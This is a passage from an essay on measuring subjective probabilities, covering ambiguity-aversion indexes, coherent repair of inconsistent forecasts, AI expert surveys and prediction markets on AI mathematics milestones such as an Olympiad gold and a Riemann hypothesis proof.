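Baillon and colleagues tested the indexes with bets on the AEX, the main index of the Amsterdam stock exchange. Their working version, Baillon, Huang and colleagues (2016), describes 104 students in Rotterdam who could win €20 depending on whether the AEX fell by more than 0.2% during the experiment, rose by more than 0.2% or did neither. The experiment lasted about 25 minutes, and the researchers paid each student for one of their choices, picked at random. In the first part, 62 students had 25 seconds for each match and the other 42 had no time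 limit. Everyone then answered similar questions with no time limit.

The researchers also had to make sure that the list of choices didn't itself produce insensitivity. People tend to switch from one option to the other near the middle of a list. If the known chances rise evenly from 0% to 100%, this habit pulls every match towards 50%. They therefore spaced the chances unevenly, so that the middle of the list was near 1/3 for single outcomes and 2/3 for pairs. With this spacing, switching near the middle would make people look less insensitive.

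Time pressure raised average insensitivity from 0.15 to 0.34, and the difference disappeared when the time limit was removed. Time pressure had no detectable effect on aversion. Without a limit, aversion was about −0.07, which indicates a slight preference for betting on the AEX. Under the straight-line rule, with aversion fixed at −0.07, someone who believed an event had a probability of 0.10 would match it at about 0.20 without time pressure and 0.27 with it. An observer who treated these matches as beliefs would wrongly conclude that time pressure had made the event seem more likely.

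Each person's indexes were fairly stable, with correlations of 0.70 to 0.89 between the two parts. But the participants were students answering similar questions within half an hour.

In a much larger study, almost 2,200 people from a Dutch household panel made choices of this kind in six waves between 2018 and 2021, including bets on a share index over six months. On average they were averse to ambiguity, though a substantial proportion preferred unknown chances. Most also showed large insensitivity, and both attitudes were stable over the years. Most people's choices contained inconsistencies that no fixed rule could fully explain, so six answers from one person may not be enough to calculate her belief reliably.

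### What insensitivity reflects

Insensitivity could be a taste, like aversion, or it could come from not having a definite probability in mind. In the second case, the six matches also give a range of probabilities. In a common version of this theory, a person gives weight 1 − e to a baseline probability p and the remaining weight e to any probability from 0 to 1. Her range for the event then runs from (1 − e)p to (1 − e)p + e, and e equals the insensitivity index. Our bettor's baseline and index are both 0.40, so her range is 0.24 to 0.64. Her first two matches were consistent with this wide range but couldn't establish it.

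Henkel (2022), in *Experimental Evidence on the Relationship between Perceived Ambiguity and Likelihood Insensitivity*, tested the second explanation on 126 people, nearly all of them students. They bet €10 on whether the average temperature would rise, fall or stay about the same from one day to the next, either four days or eight weeks ahead. Henkel also asked them for their best guess at each probability and how precise they thought that guess was. The table gives averages for the 113 people whose answers he analyzed. They faced two different ways of dividing temperature changes into the three outcomes.

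| | Four days ahead | Eight weeks ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Width of stated range | 0.27 | 0.45 |
| Insensitivity, first division | 0.46 | 0.66 |
| Insensitivity, second division | 0.51 | 0.67 |
| Aversion, first division | −0.13 | −0.14 |
| Aversion, second division | −0.13 | −0.11 |

People whose stated range widened most became most insensitive, and those whose range hardly changed showed no increase. The correlation between the width of a person's range and their insensitivity was 0.40 to 0.54. This is good evidence that vague beliefs cause at least part of the insensitivity, though people were not paid for the ranges they gave. Henkel's lists rose in even steps of 5 points, so switching near the middle may have raised all four insensitivity averages. Such switching is less likely to explain the increase between four days and eight weeks, because the lists were the same.

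Most bets on AI run for longer than eight weeks, and they concern a new technology rather than the weather. Henkel cites a study by Anantanasuwong and colleagues in which investors were more insensitive when betting on Bitcoin than on a world share index. He finds this plausible because Bitcoin is a new technology. If AI has the same effect, matches for AI events will cluster in the middle, and a match of 0.30 could come from someone who thinks the event quite unlikely.

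### Other sets of bets

The cancellation can also work with other numbers of outcomes. Baillon, Bleichrodt and colleagues (2021) proved in *Belief hedges* that both indexes are 0 for every neutral person if the set of events meets two conditions, and that no other set guarantees this. They named such a set a belief hedge, by analogy with a financial hedge, in which uncertain gains and losses offset each other. The first condition is that each outcome belongs to exactly half of the events. The second is that the sizes of the events containing an outcome add up to the same total for every outcome, where an event's size is the number of outcomes in it. In the six bets, each outcome belongs to one single event and two pairs, which is three of the six events, with a total size of 5.

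Measuring both indexes takes at least six bets. Suppose an observer saved time by dropping the bets on a score below 70% and on its opposite. Each outcome would still belong to half of the four remaining events, so b would still be correct. But the sizes of the events containing each outcome would add up to 3 for the two higher outcomes and 4 for the lowest, so a would no longer work. A neutral person who gave the lowest outcome a probability of 0.25 would get an insensitivity of 0.25 instead of 0.

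Using more outcomes makes the results more reliable. Baillon and colleagues recommend one bet on each outcome and one on its opposite, so five bands of test scores would need ten matched bets.

### Searching for equally likely events

Another method avoids known chances. The observer looks for a score at which our bettor is equally willing to bet that the top score will be higher or lower. Suppose she settles on 87%. Both bets depend on the same unknown test result, so her feelings about unknown chances should affect both equally, and the observer infers that she gives a score above 87% a probability of 1/2. The observer then divides the range above 87% in the same way. If she is indifferent at 93%, she gives a score above 93% a probability of 1/4. If she then divides the range from 87% to 93% at 90.5%, she gives a score above 90.5% a probability of 3/8, or 0.375. Her degree of belief in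 a score of at least 90% is therefore between 0.375 and 0.5.

In *The Rich Domain of Uncertainty* (2010), Abdellaoui, Baillon and colleagues used this method with 62 students. The bets were on a French share index, the temperature in Paris and the temperature in a remote country, all on a day about three months away. The prize was €1,000. Half of the students made only hypothetical choices, and in the other half the researchers paid out on one choice by one student. When the researchers repeated the first division later in the session, the students' answers were much the same, with correlations above 0.85. The students' probabilities for Paris were close to the historical record. For the share index, they overestimated the frequency of large movements, especially rises.

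The method needs neither a straight line nor an estimate of anyone's ambiguity aversion, which is an advantage over the six bets. But the observer must be able to divide the event finely, which is possible for a test score but not for the signing of an AI treaty, which has no scale. Each division also depends on the earlier ones, so a mistake about the 87% would carry over to the rest. Baillon (2008), in *Eliciting Subjective Probabilities Through Exchangeable Events*, confirmed that a preference for betting on familiar subjects doesn't distort the results. He also found signs that the probabilities may fail to add up, in which case two equally likely halves needn't each have a probability of one half.

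Abdellaoui and colleagues then measured how willing the students were to bet at each probability, and found that one person's aversion and insensitivity could vary widely between sources of uncertainty. A source is a group of events that the same mechanism produces, such as the movements of one share index. Baillon, Bleichrodt and colleagues (2023) built a general theory on this finding in *Source Theory*. It keeps Savage's probabilities but gives each source its own rule for turning them into choices. So an observer can't use our bettor's insensitivity in bets on share prices to correct her matches for AI.

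### Errors that six matches leave in place

Even bets on the same subject may not all belong to one source. Baillon and colleagues (2021) illustrate this with Ellsberg's urn of 30 red balls and 60 black or yellow ones. If the balls are numbered, an observer can divide the draws into red balls, odd-numbered balls that aren't red, and even-numbered balls that aren't red. Each group has a known chance of 1/3, so both indexes will probably be 0. Dividing the draws into red, black and yellow brings the ambiguity back. Our bettor may have a clearer idea of when companies will release models than of how the models will score, so dividing the future by release date would make her look less insensitive than dividing it by score.

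The observer can test for this by repeating the six bets with other boundaries, such as 60% and 85%. If her aversion is still 0.20 and her insensitivity is still 0.40, that also supports the straight line. Baillon and colleagues proved that, under some technical conditions, the indexes are the same for every division only if her matches lie on a straight line.

Changing the event boundaries will not reveal that the prize's value depends on which event occurs. Someone with our bettor's beliefs and no dislike of unknown chances would match the threshold event at 0.57 instead of 0.40 if a dollar would be worth twice as much to her once a model reached 90%. She would match the other two outcomes at about 0.25 and 0.18, and each pair of outcomes at the sum of their separate matching probabilities. Both of her indexes would therefore be 0, which would not reveal the error.

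Small mistakes change the calculated belief more when a person is more insensitive, because the formula divides by 1 − a. If our bettor matched the threshold event at 0.39 instead of 0.34, her calculated belief would rise from 0.40 to 0.44. With an insensitivity of 0.67, about the average for Henkel's weather bets eight weeks ahead, the same mistake would raise it from 0.40 to 0.47. Some people's answers can't be used. Henkel excluded nine of his 126 participants because they repeatedly rated single outcomes higher on average than pairs, and two more because they chose the same option every time.

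The method is also unsuitable for very unlikely events. Baillon and colleagues advise against using events to which a person gives a probability below 0.05 or above 0.95. In *Zooming in on ambiguity attitudes*, Baillon and Emirmahmutoglu (2018) found that people gave very unlikely events too much weight, and gave them more weight alone than as part of a larger event. Only a third of their participants were close to neutral. Someone who thinks an AI catastrophe has a probability of 0.01 might therefore give it a much higher matching probability, and the straight line wouldn't correct the error.

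After some practice, the Rotterdam students without a time limit took about 17 seconds per match, or less than two minutes for the six matches needed for one event. At that speed, a survey of 30 unrelated AI events would need 180 matches and take 51 minutes, compared with nine minutes for one match per event.

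## AI experts whose answers change with the question

In surveys about the future of AI, AI researchers give probabilities or dates but do not bet on them, so they lose nothing if their answers are wrong or contradict each other. This lets the organizers cover many events quickly, but a small change in a question can move the answers by decades, and no one has to defend the difference.

### All tasks or all occupations

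*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) reports surveys of 738 researchers in 2022 and 2,778 in 2023. According to AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), the organizers of the 2023 survey emailed people who had published at six leading AI venues the year before. About 15% of those they reached replied, and the organizers offered each respondent $50 regardless of their answers.

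*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) and later surveys asked some researchers when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and asked others the same about every occupation. Both questions were about what would be feasible, whether or not anyone adopted it. The table gives the year in which each combined forecast reached 50%.

| Survey | Researchers | Every task | Every occupation | Gap in years |
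|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 2136 | 75 |
| 2022 | 738 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 |

If occupations consist of tasks, machines that can do every task can do every occupation, so the date for occupations should be no later than the date for tasks. In 2023 the researchers also estimated what fraction of the way to human level their own areas had progressed while they worked in them. At that rate, the median area would reach human level in 19 years, compared with 24 years for every task and 93 for every occupation.

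In an earlier version of the paper, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) suggest several explanations for the difference between the answers about tasks and those about occupations. Only the people asked about tasks were told to assume that science would continue without major disruption. The people asked about occupations first gave dates for truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and named an occupation they expected to be among the last to be automated. They may also have thought more about physical work, or about adoption.

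Disruption is unlikely to explain the whole gap. Suppose the second group gives every occupation a probability of 0.20 by 2047, which is between the 0.10 it gives for 2037 and the 0.50 it gives for 2116. The first group gives every task 0.50 by 2047 if nothing disrupts science. For both groups to be right, a major disruption would need a probability of at least 0.60.

Different people answered the two questions, so these results don't show that any one researcher is inconsistent, but bets could. If a researcher held both views and expected no disruption, she would pay $50 for a $100 ticket on every task by 2047 and sell a $100 ticket on every occupation for $20. She would lose at least $30 whatever happened, because whenever the ticket she bought paid $100, she would owe $100 on the one she sold. This Dutch book would show that her two probabilities were inconsistent, but not which one she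 should change.

### A fixed year or a fixed probability

Half of the researchers in each survey gave the probability that a milestone would be reached by each of three dates. The other half gave the number of years until the probability reached 10%, 50% and 90%. Both sets of answers describe points on the same curve, so they should agree. In 2023, the answers about fixed dates implied a 50% chance of machines doing every task within 34 years, while the answers about fixed probabilities implied the same chance within 17 years.

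Grace and colleagues fitted a curve to each person's three answers and averaged the curves from both formats. This gave the 24 years, or 2047, in the table, a date that neither format produced on its own. AI Impacts (2017) found the same pattern among AI experts and online workers in 2016, but did not know which format was more reliable. The 2019 survey behind *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) also varied the horizons, giving one group the 10, 20 and 40 years used in 2016 and the other 10, 20 and 50.

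The gap doesn't always appear. Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective Experience in AI Systems*, asked 582 AI researchers and 825 US adults when an AI system would have subjective experience, and found that people's median dates did not differ significantly between the question formats. The researchers' answers did differ for later dates. Those who gave a probability for 2100 had a median of 70%, while those who gave a year for a 90% probability had a median of 2100.

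One likely reason is that people who had to name a year couldn't answer "never". The researchers gave "never" an average probability of 29%, and someone who gives it that probability can't name a year by which the event is 90% likely to have happened.

### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

In *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) surveyed more than 4,000 AI researchers, probably the largest group so far, to understand their attitudes. The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) is a better source of recent forecasts with dates. It regularly questions AI experts, members of the public and superforecasters (people with a record of accurate forecasts).

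The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports the panel's answers from April and May 2026 on artificial general intelligence (AGI). The institute defined AGI as a commercially available system that outperforms 90% of professionals on at least 90% of the non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labor. Panelists first gave the probability that most of the panel would agree, before 2100, that AGI exists, which let them account for the possibility that it never will. They then said when they expected that agreement, assuming it happens.

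The median expert gave an 80% probability that AGI arrives this century and, assuming it does, a 25% chance by 2039, 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065. If we treat these medians as one person's answers, the overall probability of AGI by 2050 is 0.80 × 0.50, or 0.40, and it reaches 0.50 only around 2057.

An earlier LEAP question caused more serious confusion. Panelists read descriptions of slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by the end of 2030, and predicted what percentage of the panel would choose each as the best match. The institute first reported the average answer for rapid progress, 23%, as a 23% chance of rapid progress. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute’s “Longitudinal Expert AI Panel” survey* (2025) points out that a predicted share of votes is not a probability. A panelist who is certain that 23% will choose "rapid" answers 23%, even though she gives "rapid" no chance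 of winning a majority. The two numbers are the same only if she expects the panel to be unanimous. The institute corrected its wording in December 2025. One of the report's authors defended the question itself, because a vote gives the organizers a result they can base rewards on.

### Five percent or one in 15 million

The format of a question can matter even more when the event is very unlikely. The institute asked members of the public how likely humans were to go extinct by 2100. *A major flaw* reports that the median answer was 5% when people gave a percentage. When they gave odds of 1 in some number, and saw examples such as the chance of being struck by lightning, the median was 1 in 15 million, which is 750,000 times smaller.

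The institute changed both the format and the examples, so we can't tell how much each contributed. Someone who thinks in percentages may treat 1% as about the smallest possible answer, while someone who has just read about lightning may think any serious answer needs several zeros. Neither median is good evidence of what these people believed beforehand. A ticket paying $100 if the event happened would be worth $5 at the first median and less than a thousandth of a cent at the second, although nobody could collect the payout.

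In a comment on *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, an employee of the institute wrote that the size of the effect had surprised the team. The employee expected the effect to be smaller among experts, most of whom had settled views, and among superforecasters, who are used to working with probabilities. That seems likely, but it is the employee's opinion rather than a test result.

The evidence of inconsistency among AI researchers is weaker. In the 2023 survey, the median probability that AI advances would cause human extinction or similarly severe disempowerment was 5%. The median probability that this would happen because humans couldn't control AI was 10%, even though that is only one way it could happen. The means reported by AI Impacts, 16.2% and 19.4%, are much closer. People often answer in round numbers, so a modest difference between groups can move a median from 5% to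 10%.

### Parts that add up to more than the whole

Psychologists have studied why the description of an event changes its judged probability. In 1994 Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler proposed support theory, in which people judge descriptions of events. Each description has some amount of support, s, which is how strong the evidence for it seems. The judged probability of A, when the alternative is B, is

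s(A) / (s(A) + s(B)).

Listing the ways an event could happen tends to make it seem more likely, because it reminds people of possibilities they had overlooked. When Tversky and Koehler asked students about the cause of a randomly chosen death, the students gave natural causes an average probability of 58%, but their averages for heart disease, cancer and other natural causes added up to 73%.

This may help explain the gap between experts' answers about tasks and their answers about occupations. Experts who have just thought about surgeons and truck drivers, and then about the last job to be automated, have already listed several ways in which full automation could fail to arrive.

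The number of categories also matters. Craig Fox and Robert Clemen reported in 2005 that people seem to start by giving every listed category the same probability and then adjust too little. Suppose our bettor gives this equal split a weight of 0.30 and her actual belief of 0.40 a weight of 0.70. With n categories, her stated probability for a score of at least 90% is

0.70 × 0.40 + 0.30 / n.

She says 0.43 if the only other category is "below 90%", and 0.33 if the observer divides the lower scores into five bands. Fox and Clemen found that the bias was weaker in people who knew more about the subject, but that leading experts in decision analysis still showed it. If LEAP had divided slow progress into "almost none" and "slow", the panel would probably have predicted more votes for the two together than it did for "slow" alone.

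### The smallest change that makes three answers agree

Suppose someone assigns a probability of 0.30 to AGI arriving by 2030, 0.40 to it arriving between 2030 and 2040, and 0.55 to it arriving by 2040. The first two add up to 0.70, which contradicts the third. Tversky and Koehler found this pattern, in which the probabilities of the parts add up to more than the probability of the whole.

The statistician Dennis Lindley, Tversky and the decision analyst Rex Brown described two ways to reconcile such answers in 1979. In the internal approach, the observer assumes that the person has coherent probabilities and that each answer is one of those probabilities plus an error. If the errors are independent and typically the same size, the observer looks for the coherent probabilities that minimize the sum of the squared changes to the answers. Here the first two answers must fall and the third must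 rise, by a total of 0.15. The sum of squares is smallest when each answer moves by 0.05, which gives 0.25, 0.35 and 0.60.

An observer who trusts one answer less can adjust it more. If the typical error in the middle answer is twice as large as in the others, its variance is four times as large, so it receives four sixths of the correction. The corrected answers are 0.275, 0.30 and 0.575.

In the external approach, the observer starts with his own probabilities and treats the person's answers as possibly biased evidence. This can correct an error that all the answers share. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of AI progress and found that experts had underestimated it, though superforecasters did worse. In LEAP's spring survey, the median expert expected AI to complete software tasks of up to 3.4 hours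 with 80% success by the end of 2026. A model reached 3.1 hours before the survey closed. An observer might raise all three of our forecaster's probabilities in response, but he would have to judge whether a bias found over 18 months also applies to forecasts for 2040. The internal approach only makes her answers agree with each other, so they could all remain too low.

The psychologist Daniel Osherson and the computer scientist Moshe Vardi extended the method of smallest change to whole panels in 2006, calling it coherent approximation. Panelists may judge different events, and the analyst looks for the coherent set of probabilities closest to all their answers. One group of AI researchers gave 0.50 for every task by 2047, and we supposed that the other gave 0.20 for every occupation. The closest coherent answer is 0.35 for both. Counting each respondent equally raises it to 0.41, because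 more people answered the question about tasks. Neither figure is either group's view, and a reader who saw only the adjusted number wouldn't know that the groups disagreed.

### Whether repair makes forecasts more accurate

Repair always helps by one measure, the sum of the three answers' quadratic scores. Each score is the squared distance between the answer and the outcome, so a lower total is better.

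| AGI arrives | Original answers | Repaired answers |
|---|---|---|
| by 2030 | 0.8525 | 0.8450 |
| between 2030 and 2040 | 0.6525 | 0.6450 |
| after 2040 or never | 0.5525 | 0.5450 |

The repaired answers score better by 0.0075 in every case, which is the sum of the three squared changes. De Finetti proved that any incoherent set of probabilities can be improved in this way. In 2009, Joel Predd and colleagues extended this result to a wide class of scoring rules that reward honest answers.

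But the guarantee applies only to the total. If AGI arrives by 2030, the forecaster's original 0.30 for that event will have been better than the repaired 0.25. The guaranteed gain is also tiny compared with the difference between a well-informed forecast and a poor one.

Tests on real forecasts have found larger gains. In 2011, Guanchun Wang and colleagues analyzed nearly half a million probability estimates from about 16,000 people for events connected with the 2008 US presidential election. Combining the estimates into a coherent set, with more weight on people who seemed more credible, improved accuracy. In 2013, Christopher Karvetski and colleagues reported that making each person's answers coherent and giving less weight to incoherent people improved on a simple average by up to 30%. Much of the benefit may therefore come from identifying careless forecasters, which would not help with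 one person's three answers. Researchers also can't yet check whether the gains extend to forecasts about 2040.

### What the repair can hide

The calculation spreads the correction over all three answers even if only one of them was thoughtless.

| Thoughtless answer | By 2030 | 2030 to 2040 | By 2040 |
|---|---|---|---|
| By 2030 | 0.15 | 0.40 | 0.55 |
| 2030 to 2040 | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.55 |
| By 2040 | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.70 |
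| Unknown, so all three move | 0.25 | 0.35 | 0.60 |

She may also have misread the second question as "If AGI hasn't arrived by 2030, how likely is it to arrive by 2040?" Her probability for the decade would then be 0.40 of the remaining 0.70, or 0.28, and her total for 2040 should be 0.58, only 0.03 above the 0.55 she gave. A misreading seems to me more likely than three equal errors, and it puts the probability for the decade at about 0.28 instead of the repaired 0.35.

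The result also depends on which questions the observer happened to ask. If the expert had also given a probability of 0.45 that AGI would not arrive by 2040, she would only have restated her third answer. But the calculation would count it as a fourth answer, and the repaired probabilities would be 0.24, 0.34 and 0.58.

We also have to choose how to measure the size of a change. Minimizing the sum of the absolute changes doesn't give a single solution here, since lowering the first answer by 0.15 counts the same as raising the third by 0.15. Minimizing a measure based on the logarithmic scoring rule moves the log-odds of each answer by the same amount and gives 0.256, 0.348 and 0.604, almost the same as least squares.

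The difference matters much more for small probabilities. Suppose someone gives an AI catastrophe a probability of 0.001 by 2030, 0.05 between 2030 and 2040, and 0.03 by 2040. Least squares would lower the first number below zero, so the closest permissible answers are 0, 0.04 and 0.04, which make a catastrophe by 2030 impossible even though the person never said it was. The logarithmic measure gives about 0.0008, 0.038 and 0.039, which keeps the first probability close to the person's original answer.

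### Asking again

The alternative is to show people the contradiction and let them resolve it. This can uncover a misread question, which no distance measure can do. In a recent survey about AI and the US economy, the organizers emailed economists, AI experts and superforecasters whose answers looked inconsistent, explained the problem and said that nobody had to change anything. They then dropped any overall forecast that still fell outside the range of the same person's forecasts for slow, moderate and rapid AI progress.

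The group results hardly changed. Economists' median forecast for annual growth up to 2030 stayed at 2.5%, and their forecast under rapid AI progress fell from 3.5% to 3.3%. That is reassuring about the medians, but individual forecasts could still have changed a great deal.

Asking again can also influence the answer. These organizers flagged some forecasts only because more than 85% of participants expected AI to have the opposite effect, which may have pushed people with unusual opinions towards the majority. Even a neutral request to reconsider may lead an expert to change whichever number is easiest to adjust. It is safer to ask her what she meant by each answer before mentioning that they conflict.

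A different answer doesn't always mean that the first one was a mistake. LEAP's experts and superforecasters rated AI's likely impact by 2040 on a ten-level scale in summer 2025 and again in spring 2026. The Forecasting Research Institute found that 15% of participants had moved up more than one level and 11% had moved down more than one. Some had presumably learned something in those nine months, and others may have answered differently simply because it was a different day. An observer who wants to correct a contradiction should therefore ask again within days, before the person's beliefs have had time to change.

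## An Olympiad bet and markets on an AI proof of the Riemann hypothesis

Unlike survey respondents, people who bet in public risk their reputations, and those who trade on a prediction market risk play money or real money. Mathematics is a good field for comparing such bets with what happened, because AI has passed two milestones that people had made numerical forecasts about: a gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025 and a proof of the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026.

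### Eight percent against sixteen

The International Math Olympiad is an annual contest in which school students attempt six problems over two days. In November 2021 Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky, two AI safety researchers who disagreed about how suddenly AI would advance, looked for an event on which their views implied different probabilities. They chose an AI winning gold by 2025. Christiano gave this a probability of 8% and Yudkowsky at least 16%, according to Manifold's *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*, a question on a play-money betting site.

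Christiano at first gave a much lower number, based on a snap judgment that 2025 was out of reach. He then looked up old problems and the scores needed for a medal, and raised his number within a week, although AI hadn't changed. In some years four or five solved problems are enough for gold, and several common types of problem, such as geometry and inequalities in three variables, suit a machine that can do long algebraic calculations. His probability depended heavily on how he described the event.

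| Event | Christiano's probability |
|---|---|
| AI reaches gold standard by the end of 2025 (before he had looked at the problems) | below 4% |
| An AI built before one of the contests up to 2025 wins gold in it | 8% |
| An AI built before one of those contests solves its hardest problem | 4% |
| An AI wins gold on the 2025 problems, with attempts allowed until the end of the year | about 10% |
| An AI wins gold on any past Olympiad, at any time | "much much higher" |

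The last four can all be true of one coherent person, because they concern different events. Christiano also suspected that the choice of event was biased, because Yudkowsky had picked the forecast he disagreed with most, which is likely to be one that Christiano had got wrong. Bets between two people are therefore a poor sample of what either believes.

### One bit of credit

The two men staked credit instead of money. If an AI won gold, Yudkowsky would gain log₂(0.16/0.08), which is 1 bit. If none did, Christiano would gain log₂(0.92/0.84), or about 0.13 bits.

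The logarithm comes from Bayes' rule. Suppose an observer trusts both men equally. A gold medal is twice as likely on Yudkowsky's view as on Christiano's, so if an AI wins one, she should then trust Yudkowsky twice as much as Christiano, a shift of one bit. If no AI wins, she should trust Christiano about 1.1 times as much as Yudkowsky. Over several unrelated bets, these ratios multiply, so their logarithms, measured in bits, add.

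A bet in points gives the same result. Each man starts with 1,000 points and bets to maximize the expected logarithm of his points. A ticket costs 0.12 points and pays 1 point if there is a gold medal. Yudkowsky buys about 379 tickets from Christiano for 45 points. Yudkowsky then has 1,333 points and Christiano 667 if there is a gold medal, or 955 and 1,045 if there isn't. Christiano later agreed that doubling anyone's trust on this evidence would be too much, since neither had studied the question carefully.

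An ordinary bet would have revealed less than the stated numbers did. If Yudkowsky had paid Christiano $12 for a ticket worth $100 in the event of a gold medal, an observer could infer only that Yudkowsky's probability was at least 0.12 and Christiano's at most 0.12. Probabilities of 0.13 and 0.11 would fit that trade, and so would 0.90 and 0.01. When credit is scored in bits, each man expects the most credit from stating his actual probability. Yudkowsky gave only a minimum, though. If he really believed 0.33, saying so would have earned him 2 bits for a gold medal and lost him 0.46 bits otherwise. He would have expected more credit from that than from stating the minimum.

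### The gold medals of July 2025

On 12 July 2025, three days before the contest, the Manifold price was 45%. By then Christiano had published detailed terms, which required that the AI be built before 15 July and finish each day's problems in 4.5 hours. Partial solutions didn't count, and a company couldn't make a hundred attempts and report the best.

Yudkowsky's forecast had been slightly different from Christiano's. He disliked an existing competition's rule that the AI must be open-source before the Olympiad began, so he had forecast that the "technical capability" would exist by the end of 2025. An AI that solved the July problems in December would have satisfied his wording but not Christiano's, and Christiano wrote that in such a case they hadn't been predicting the same event. The Manifold question paid out if either man acknowledged that an AI had succeeded, so traders argued about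 whether Yudkowsky might do so because of a model tested after the contest.

The results came quickly enough to make most of this irrelevant. Google and OpenAI each announced that one of its models had solved the same five of the six problems, just enough for gold, so Yudkowsky earned his bit.

Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* (2025) argues that the medals were weak evidence of progress. Five of the six problems were of easy or medium difficulty, which had happened only once before since 2000, and AI systems could already solve problems that hard. The sixth was so difficult that no model found the right answer. A more typical set of problems might have left both companies without a medal, or shown that their models could do more. Christiano had given an AI a 4% chance of solving the hardest problem, and both models failed it. He had said before the contest that public progress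 in AI mathematics was near the 90th percentile of what he expected, which roughly fits the 8% chance he had given an AI of winning gold.

### Forecasts of a proof

The Riemann hypothesis, proposed in 1859, is a claim about how the prime numbers are distributed. It is one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, each of which carries a $1 million prize from the Clay Mathematics Institute. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and the company's AI model Claude had proved it. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step (Williams, 2026, *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*). Independent mathematicians ran several checking programs on the proof and confirmed it the next day.

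Few forecasters had expected this so soon. Days earlier, the central estimate on Metaculus, a site where people submit forecasts without staking money, was 2035, according to *Has the Riemann hypothesis fallen?* (Häggström, 2026). A month before the announcement, the mathematician Terence Tao had suggested 2050. In July 2025, the Metaculus estimate had been April 2044, as listed beside casens's *When will the Twin Prime Conjecture be resolved?* (2021). That November, a second Metaculus question on the same hypothesis, listed beside isinlor's *Will the next Millennium Prize Problem be solved by AI?* (2020), had an estimate of December 2059. These two estimates were more than 15 years apart, and both came from small groups, with 65 forecasters on the first question and 21 on the second.

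Three questions on Manifold covered related events: *OpenAI discovers the first proof of the Riemann Hypothesis before 2027?*, *Will AI solve one of 129 major mathematical conjectures before year X?* and *Will Artificial Intelligence solve a Millennium Prize Problem before 2030?* Solflare offered a real-money contract, *When will the next Millennium Prize be awarded?* Metaculus had a demanding question about Millennium problems, *When will an AI system, operating independently, solve or determine the undecidability* (2024).

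| Event | Date | Price or median | After Alpöge's proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anyone settles the Riemann hypothesis | July 2025 | April 2044 | It has happened |
| OpenAI publishes the first proof before 2027 | April 2026 | 3% | It can't happen |
| AI proves one of 129 conjectures before 2027 | April 2026 | 29% | Arguable for a joint proof |
| AI solves a Millennium problem before 2030 | July 2025 | 31% | Arguable for a joint proof |
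| The Clay Institute awards a prize before 2027 | June 2026 | 3% | No award yet |
| An AI working independently solves a Millennium problem, and a journal publishes it | June 2026 | December 2035 | Not yet |

The OpenAI question had stood at 5% in December 2025, when Manifold listed 25 traders on it. Its rules settle it as "no" if anyone else publishes a valid proof first. People who bet against it because they thought the problem was too hard for AI therefore won, even though they were wrong about the difficulty. The 3% was not the market's probability that AI would help prove the Riemann hypothesis in 2026, so scoring it as one would be a mistake.

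The contract on the Clay Institute's prize had the same price, even though an award in 2026 had almost no chance of happening. Naru News' *What are the Millennium Prize Problems* explains that the prize rules require a solution to appear in a refereed journal or similar and then survive at least two years of scrutiny, so an award in 2026 would have needed a solution published by 2024. AIAIAI.FYI's *Clay Institute says Anthropic's Riemann proof is historic* (2026) reports that the institute won't pay for the new proof until mathematicians understand and broadly accept it.

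Wording can also make a price meaningless. Manifold's *Will a Human or AI model solve the Riemann hypothesis by 2028?* offered four answers, and in February 2026 "no proof" stood at 75%. But the rules cancel every bet if no verified proof appears in time, so a bet on "no proof" could never win. The other three answers (a human, an AI, or both together) cost about 25 points in total, and anyone who bought all three would have received 100 points if a proof met the conditions and a refund otherwise. A model could satisfy another Manifold question, *Will an AI model write the proof to the Riemann Hypothesis*, by reciting a proof that a human had found.

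### When a price is an average belief

Even when the wording is clear, a market price combines the beliefs of people who disagree. In 2006 the economists Justin Wolfers and Eric Zitzewitz showed when it equals their average. Suppose each trader maximizes the expected logarithm of her wealth. With wealth w and a degree of belief p, she buys

w(p − π) / (π(1 − π))

tickets at price π, where a negative number means that she sells. Purchases must equal sales, so these numbers add up to zero, which happens only when π is the average of the traders' beliefs weighted by their wealth. The imaginary bet in points between Christiano and Yudkowsky was a market of this kind. They had equal wealth and beliefs of 0.08 and 0.16, and the price was 0.12.

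Charles Manski, another economist, had shown that a different kind of trader can produce a different price from the same beliefs. Suppose the two men care only about their expected winnings, and neither can risk more than 1,000 points. At any price below 0.16, Yudkowsky wants to spend all his points on tickets, enough for more than 6,000. Christiano's limit lets him sell fewer than 1,200. The price rises until Yudkowsky no longer cares whether he buys, so it ends up at 0.16 instead of 0.12.

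With many such traders, all with the same budget, the price settles where it equals the share of traders whose belief exceeds it. At a price of 0.03, for example, 3% of traders have a degree of belief above 0.03. Their beliefs could be anywhere from just above 0.03 to 1, and the other traders' beliefs anywhere from 0 to 0.03. The average belief can therefore lie anywhere between π² and 2π − π², where π is the price. That range is 0.09% to 5.9% for a price of 3%, and 10% to 52% for the 31% price on AI solving a Millennium problem before 2030.

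Wolfers and Zitzewitz found that prices are usually close to traders' average belief when traders dislike risk to a normal degree and their beliefs vary in realistic ways. This supports reading a price of 31% as roughly the average belief, but gives less support for reading a price of 3% that way, because an error of two percentage points would be two-thirds of the price.

### Prices nobody bothers to correct

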